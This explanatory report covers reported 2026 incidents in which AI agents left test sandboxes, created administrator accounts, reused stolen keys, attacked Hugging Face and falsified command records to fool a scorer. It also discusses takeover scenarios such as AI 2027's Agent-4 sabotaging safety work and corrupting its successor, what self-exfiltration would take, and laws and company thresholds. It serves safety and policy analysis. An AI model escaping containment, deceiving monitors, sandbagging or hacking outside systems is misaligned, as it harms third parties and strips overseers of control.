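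The agents' access could outlast the run in which they gained it. They created administrator accounts and left stolen key material in shared storage. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found some of that material during a separate test and used it to regain administrator control. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents had planned this.

Vinge's prisoner and the AI in Yudkowsky's role-plays both aim to escape, and they do it by influencing their keepers. OpenAI's agents partly resemble them, because they knew they were isolated and worked for days to get around it. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, and they attacked software rather than manipulating people. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Claude's four incidents resemble these scenarios less, since the models already had internet access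 and were still trying to complete their exercises.

A system can be hard to contain simply because its task seems easier to complete from outside the test environment, even if it does not value freedom for its own sake.

### Warnings of worse, or ordinary security failures

McKerchar argued on the blog of the security company Sophos that the Hugging Face incident was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that the outcome still depends on the security fundamentals of the past three decades. Many details support this view. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials and let a test continue after an alert. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that the test machines were offline, and Claude got into its targets with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

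OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and Cotra told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look just as hard for holes. The July repair supports her argument, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a previously unknown flaw. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder, though that broad definition also includes much milder behaviour.

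Ordinary security failures explain most of how the models reached the outside world, but not why they attacked real organisations there, and better sandboxes would not remove that tendency. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The improvement suggests that training can reduce the behaviour. However, the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

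## How an intelligence explosion and a breach could combine

An intelligence explosion and a containment breach can each happen without the other. None of the AI systems that left their test environments in 2026 went on to improve itself, and AI research sped up without help from an escaped model. If both happen, the order affects how capable the system is when it gets out and how likely people are to notice in time.

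| Sequence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A breach, then an explosion | A system that can survive outside, obtain a lot of computing power and do AI research there |
| An explosion, then a breach | A self-sustaining feedback loop inside a company, and containment that falls behind it |
| An explosion with no breach | The same feedback loop, and people who give the resulting systems access and authority |
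| A breach with no explosion | An agent that can get through one gap in its boundary |

### A breach first

Self-exfiltration would put a working copy of the system where its developer could not shut it down, retrain it or read its reasoning. The copy could make more copies, so finding one would not end the problem. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

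An escaped system would need much more than its weights. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose safety team finds in January 2027 that its latest model might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Nobody in the story knows how well the model would manage over the following weeks. An escaped system would need specialised chips with enough memory for terabytes of weights, and either money to rent them or a way to use them unnoticed. It might also need accounts that require a person's identity or phone number, an obstacle that Claude met in one of the 2026 incidents. Once discovered, it might also need protection, and US intelligence agencies in the story worry that the model could ally itself with a foreign adversary.

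Setting off an intelligence explosion from outside would be much harder than surviving there. In Ord's version of the growth equation, the speed of research depends on C, the computing power that runs the AI researchers:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose a copy escapes with its developer's latest software but gets only 1% of the developer's computing power. If λ is 1, its research goes 1% as fast, so an improvement that takes the developer 4.5 months takes the copy more than 37 years. If λ is ½, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, having fewer researchers slows the copy less, and the same improvement takes it 45 months. The equation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which would also be scarce for the copy. The developer would still have the original model and a hundred times as much computing power, so it would pull further ahead.

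To overcome this disadvantage, an escaped system would have to take over as much computing power as a large company has, or keep stealing its former developer's discoveries. A system might do better to stay in the data centre and secretly run copies of itself on the developer's own machines, where the chips, code and data for AI research already are. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a cluster of the company's research machines in July 2026, although there is no sign that they meant to use it this way.

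An escaped system could do serious harm without improving itself. If Chan and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's computing power is right, and expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, 1% of that computing power could do the work of about 200,000 researchers. The system could put that labour into hacking or fraud instead of AI research.

### An explosion first, inside a company

In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, the escape comes after the explosion. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for a reading group on the book, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases:

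1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The system takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion, perhaps gaining important abilities it lacked.
3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they cannot resist.

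Bostrom named six abilities that would help an AI system: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He called an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system that was good only at AI research could use that skill to build the others. By the time it tested its containment, it could be far better at hacking and persuasion than the people who designed the barriers.

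The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have not taken over the world.

Human history partly supports Davis. A member of the reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but much less powerful, because they lacked the knowledge that later generations accumulated. This is less reassuring about AI trained on human writing, which starts with much of that knowledge. Such a system would still need access to equipment, money and people to use that knowledge.

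Events since 2014 fit the first phase of the scenario fairly well, but breaches have happened earlier than Bostrom described. Models learned to hack well enough to escape a sandbox while people were still directing most AI research. OpenAI's agents also falsified records, which resembles the deception in the third phase, but they did it to fool an imagined scorer and had no long-term plan. Developers have therefore had a chance to study escapes by systems that were not trying to take over anything.

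### An explosion in which nothing escapes

The main danger in *AI 2027* comes from Agent-4, an AI system that has no reason to leave its developer's data centre. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. Its training rewarded success at tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting to advance AI research and treats most other things as annoying constraints. OpenBrain trusts it with the company's cybersecurity and with designing its successor, Agent-5, so it stays and secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

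The company does get warnings. Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also show signs that it is thinking about deception. But each result could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

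Agent-5 then gains influence mostly by ordinary means, such as giving good advice, lobbying and making itself useful to officials. By mid-2028 it has almost complete autonomy. People must still approve its major decisions, but they nearly always accept its recommendations. In 2030, a successor that Agent-5 designed together with a Chinese AI system kills nearly everyone. In the scenario's other ending, the committee slows development and people stay in control.

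*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides this kind of outcome into four steps: people transfer important authority to AI systems, their own influence erodes, they lose every realistic way to restore it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, because people who have delegated authority may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. In *AI 2027*, people lose that ability because the monitoring fails and officials come to depend on Agent-5. According to *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could bring this about even with the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

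When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to become as capable as people, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that AI had progressed at 58% to 66% of the pace described in the scenario. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it projects that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence will happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

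*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent LessWrong post that follows 53 of the predictions, similarly found that most of those about capabilities were running late. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best actual score at that point was 74.5%. Predictions about safety and security did better. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the project, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025, then earlier again in the first months of 2026.

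By late 2026, the real feedback loop was closer to the one in the scenario, where AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast by about the end of the year. METR's October estimate implies that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, although METR measured overall capabilities rather than algorithmic progress alone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues were less successful in predicting breaches. Their account of 2026 focuses on spies, who steal a model's weights in February 2027, and includes nothing like the escapes that four real developers reported. There is some reason for hope in the fact that investigators could still read the reasoning of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and they learned a good deal about the agents' motives from it. In the scenario, Agent-4 reasons in a form that people cannot read, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their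 story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English. But Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6, report that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

### A breach without an explosion

All the breaches known so far required an agent that was good at hacking and a gap in its containment, but no progress towards superintelligence. They did limited harm, partly because the systems were pursuing narrow tasks and people could still shut them down.

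Future breaches could be much worse even if AI never improved itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. An agent could disable a hospital network to pass a test without being generally more intelligent than its developers.

Developers can also learn from small breaches how to prevent larger ones, if they have time. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

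### Why speed makes mistakes more dangerous

Ord argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Companies would have less time to deliberate, safety researchers less time to test their methods, and society less time to understand what was happening. Capabilities might also rise more from one model to the next, so people would lose the chance to learn from damage done by systems of intermediate power.

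OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs of agents on the internet to discover that they had probably attacked Hugging Face. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, those eight weeks would bring as much progress as about 18 months do now. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so 18 months of progress at that rate would multiply it more than 20-fold.

This calculation is not a forecast. Better monitors might find such a problem in hours, and a company might stop development while it investigated. But if people needed the same eight weeks and development continued, the model could be several generations old by the time they understood the problem.

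Chan and colleagues expect the danger to vary from field to field. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attacks and fixes, though organisations may still be slow to install the fixes. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. The order of discoveries matters too, since a model that can help make biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

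Chan and colleagues warn that as AI systems do more AI research and people do less, the people checking the work may lose the expertise and opportunity to recognise and fix problems. Using AI systems as supervisors might help, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

The feedback loop could also make one failure permanent. Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Agent-4 does this when it designs Agent-5, and no later model in that ending serves the company's intentions. When people design each new model, they can correct the last one's faults, although they may also repeat them. Once a misaligned model designs its successor, shutting it down may not be enough, because the successor may already share its aims.

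Fast progress is not automatically catastrophic. Sienicki and Sienicki note that capabilities can grow faster than people's means of control while existing safeguards still have a comfortable margin. A developer that started with strong isolation and well-tested monitors could tolerate more acceleration than one with neither.

### Whether one actor would pull ahead

The takeover stories usually assume that one company or system gets so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the world before others could respond. Hanson argued that progress in AI depends on many separate insights, which organisations share, sell and copy. Farming and industry had greatly accelerated economic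 growth without any one village or factory taking over the world. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence might make the economy grow much faster, but expected many participants to share in the growth.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI system could immediately build an improvement into its own design, while a rival with a different design might be unable to copy it. Today's large language models fit Hanson's view better on this point, because developers use similar methods and often adopt one another's ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

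But when progress is faster, a lag of the same length leaves a rival further behind in capability. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of today's progress. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival in the summer of 2027. Its AI systems speed up research 25 times, while the rival's speed it up ten times. At OpenBrain's pace, two months equal about four years of ordinary research.

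Ideas may also spread less freely than in 2008 if companies keep their best systems for internal use, as most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. Rivals cannot copy a model from its public release if it is never released, though they can still hire staff, steal secrets or make the same discoveries themselves.

The research organisation RAND modelled competing blocs, comparing them by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In the model, the blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap between them grows irreversibly. A leader can pull away because its best AI speeds up AI research, or because it earns money from widespread use and invests that money in more AI. Competition among several actors therefore does not guarantee a lasting balance of power.

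A decisive lead would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into an overwhelming one, which might tempt rivals to attack first. Within a country, automating important government functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

Competition among many AI systems would make it harder for any one of them to take over, because defenders would have comparable AI. But there would also be more laboratories a system could escape from. The incidents of 2026 came from four developers, and Hanson's argument is no reason to expect all of them to contain their models equally well.

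### Slow adoption and faster safety work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that AI will transform society much more gradually. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. To adopt AI, organisations have to change how they work, and hospitals and other institutions where mistakes have serious consequences have good reasons to move slowly. As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, AI would have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and society would have time to adapt.

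This is a strong objection to the later part of *AI 2027*, where governments and armed forces hand important work to AI within months. Chan and colleagues accept the related point that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remained slow. But slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a software intelligence explosion, because the AI companies already use their own models in research. It would also give little protection against a breach, since an agent can break into a computer whose owner has not adopted AI.

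Safety work might speed up too. AI systems can look for security flaws, test new models and monitor far more agents than people could. They also allow some checks that are impossible with human employees. In *AI 2027*, supervisors can erase a model's memory of a question and ask it again in different words to see whether its answers are consistent. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, faster progress does not by itself cause safety to fall behind.

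Whether that happens depends largely on how well people can check the results. For example, in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents relied on scoring rules that people had written. OpenBrain also uses each model to help make the next one safe, but its plan fails because researchers cannot tell whether a model has become honest or has only learned to look honest. Agent-4 does most of its safety research properly, but holds back on the small part that might expose it or solve the problem.

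## Rules and company policies that name these events

A developer that waits for everyone to agree that an intelligence explosion has begun will probably act too late. The leading companies have therefore written down in advance what they would treat as the start of one, and lawmakers have defined which AI incidents a developer must report.

### The companies' thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting them would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, about four weeks, for several months. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently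 reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The speed test for Critical would give a late warning. It is met only after progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for three months, and by then the company will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The test based on a superhuman researcher could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not explained how such a system would differ from today's narrowly superhuman ones, or what safeguards would be good enough. The critique also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

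Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much closer to current conditions than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The doubling refers to AI progress, not staff productivity, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold one. METR's October estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is close to Anthropic's doubling and far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, although the two companies measure from different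 baselines.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a speed-up it expects but has not yet seen.

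Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. In the stricter first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, but with several companies close together, that condition may never hold.

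The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, but it does not clearly require one for a finding about future models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but that review may be private. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report anyway, as part of its wider assessment of the company.

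The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and a higher one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. At both levels, the framework calls for tighter security and a documented argument that the risks are acceptable before a public release or large-scale use inside the company. It gives no figure for "substantially", so the company has more room for judgement than Anthropic does.

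Rules and policies are less definite about escape than about self-improvement. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it put self-replication, evading safeguards and resisting shutdown into new "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control, defined as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model in the top tier can outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. This threshold is awkward to apply because a developer could not rely on monitoring to find out that a model had reached it.

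### What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with two sets of rules. One is California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The other is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 counted the escape of model weights, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, as a safety incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act much closer to California's law.

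| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of model weights | Only if it leads to death or injury | Largely as in California | Yes, including self-exfiltration |
| Autonomous action | Only if it causes catastrophic harm | Largely as in California | If it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach or other serious harm |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Largely as in California | Depends on the harm it causes |
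| Who reports, and to whom | The developer, to the state's emergency services office | The developer, to a new state office | The company that signed the code, to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |

California defines "catastrophic" as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The provision on weights requires a report only if someone is hurt, so a model could copy itself to a stranger's computer and run there for months without triggering it. Only one California provision does not depend on harm. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows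 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but they did not copy their weights out, and there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. In California, only the provision on deception might therefore apply. The agents got around the isolation that OpenAI had imposed and falsified some records of their commands, which seems to fit that provision, but they were trying to fool an imagined scorer during a hacking test in which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. A regulator would have to decide whether the test was designed to produce deception and whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about both.

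If the provision did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident when it linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July if the act had been in force. The European code fits the incident best because it covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury, and its five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. It is less clear how the code applies to the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already public.

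The attack also only partly fits OpenAI's own definitions. Its description of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it, and the agents copied private data and credentials. But the harm was far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, the same as California's. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 only High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not make the models Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how that threshold worked.

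The *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A single attack that relied partly on passwords and keys users had left in public is weak evidence of the first ability. It is better evidence of the second, depending on how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI later announced, after testing more advanced capabilities, that it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

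### Seeing inside and sealing off automated research

These reporting rules apply mostly after something has gone wrong. An intelligence explosion could start inside a company without any incident, and Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements to report. They therefore recommend that governments first find out what is happening inside these companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research budgets and what has gone wrong with internal systems. Governments could also place outside inspectors in the companies, as the US already does at nuclear power stations and large banks.

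This is the easiest of their proposals to defend, because the data would be useful whether or not an explosion is coming. But the figures that would best show whether the loop is speeding up are also valuable to competitors, and a threshold set too low would burden companies whose models pose little risk. Reporting by itself also does nothing to slow a company down.

The second priority is the ability to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further scaling depend on adequate safety measures, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some tests and uses of automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. The July attack supports this, since the agents reached the internet through a shared service that a fully separate network would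 not have had. But isolation makes research agents less useful if they need outside software or data, and it offers little protection against a system that stays inside and corrupts its successor.

Chan and colleagues themselves warn that governments could abuse such powers. A badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favours. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. They recommend weighing both problems against the risk of an unchecked explosion, but do not estimate any of the three.

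Their third priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans for extreme AI progress, limits on how governments themselves use AI, and better medical defences against engineered diseases. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI progress stayed at its present pace, so the case for them depends less on forecasts. Chan and colleagues want governments to begin now because the measures take years to put in place. On their own, the measures would not stop a system from escaping or a company from pulling ahead.

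### A waiting period between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company would have to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun a voluntary experiment with a 14-day wait.

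Ord's idea of generation time, the length of one cycle of AI improvement, helps estimate the effect of a compulsory wait. The wait sets a minimum generation time, even if training becomes almost instantaneous. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and if each improves AI by 10%, capability grows about 12-fold. A 60-day wait allows six generations and growth of about 77%, and a 90-day wait allows four and growth of about 46%. The 10% is only an illustration, but a longer wait makes a large difference whenever the cycle would otherwise be fast. At today's pace, with months between major models, a 14-day wait changes little.

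The rule also has loopholes. The previous model can continue its research during the wait, and a company that keeps improving one model in small steps could argue about when its training finished. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. He thinks development has to stop.

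Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic has taken two steps larger than the wait. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh, and it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The training delay directly slows the feedback loop. The release pause protects the public from misuse, but the loop can continue while the company uses its models internally.

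Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports some critics' suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy to draw regulators' attention while the company keeps racing to develop AI. A leading AI company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals. That is a good reason for outsiders to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

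Competition is a more practical obstacle. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would let a demonstrably less cautious rival overtake it. Few companies would make the promise without this exception, but two companies that each regard the other as less cautious could both use it to ignore their limits.

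### Limits measured by perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed on 30 November to keep building more intelligent AI, with shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up in capability.

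The suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had put it forward eight days earlier. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number, it does not depend on a list of tasks that models soon outgrow, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before they finish training it.

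In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. A company near the limit could game the measure by no longer improving its pretraining and putting the effort into later training, which would make the model more capable while its score stayed the same.

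Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. That would be enough to cancel the near-doubling that METR measured at Anthropic, but probably not for long, because companies would have a strong incentive to get better at the kinds of training the cap doesn't restrict.
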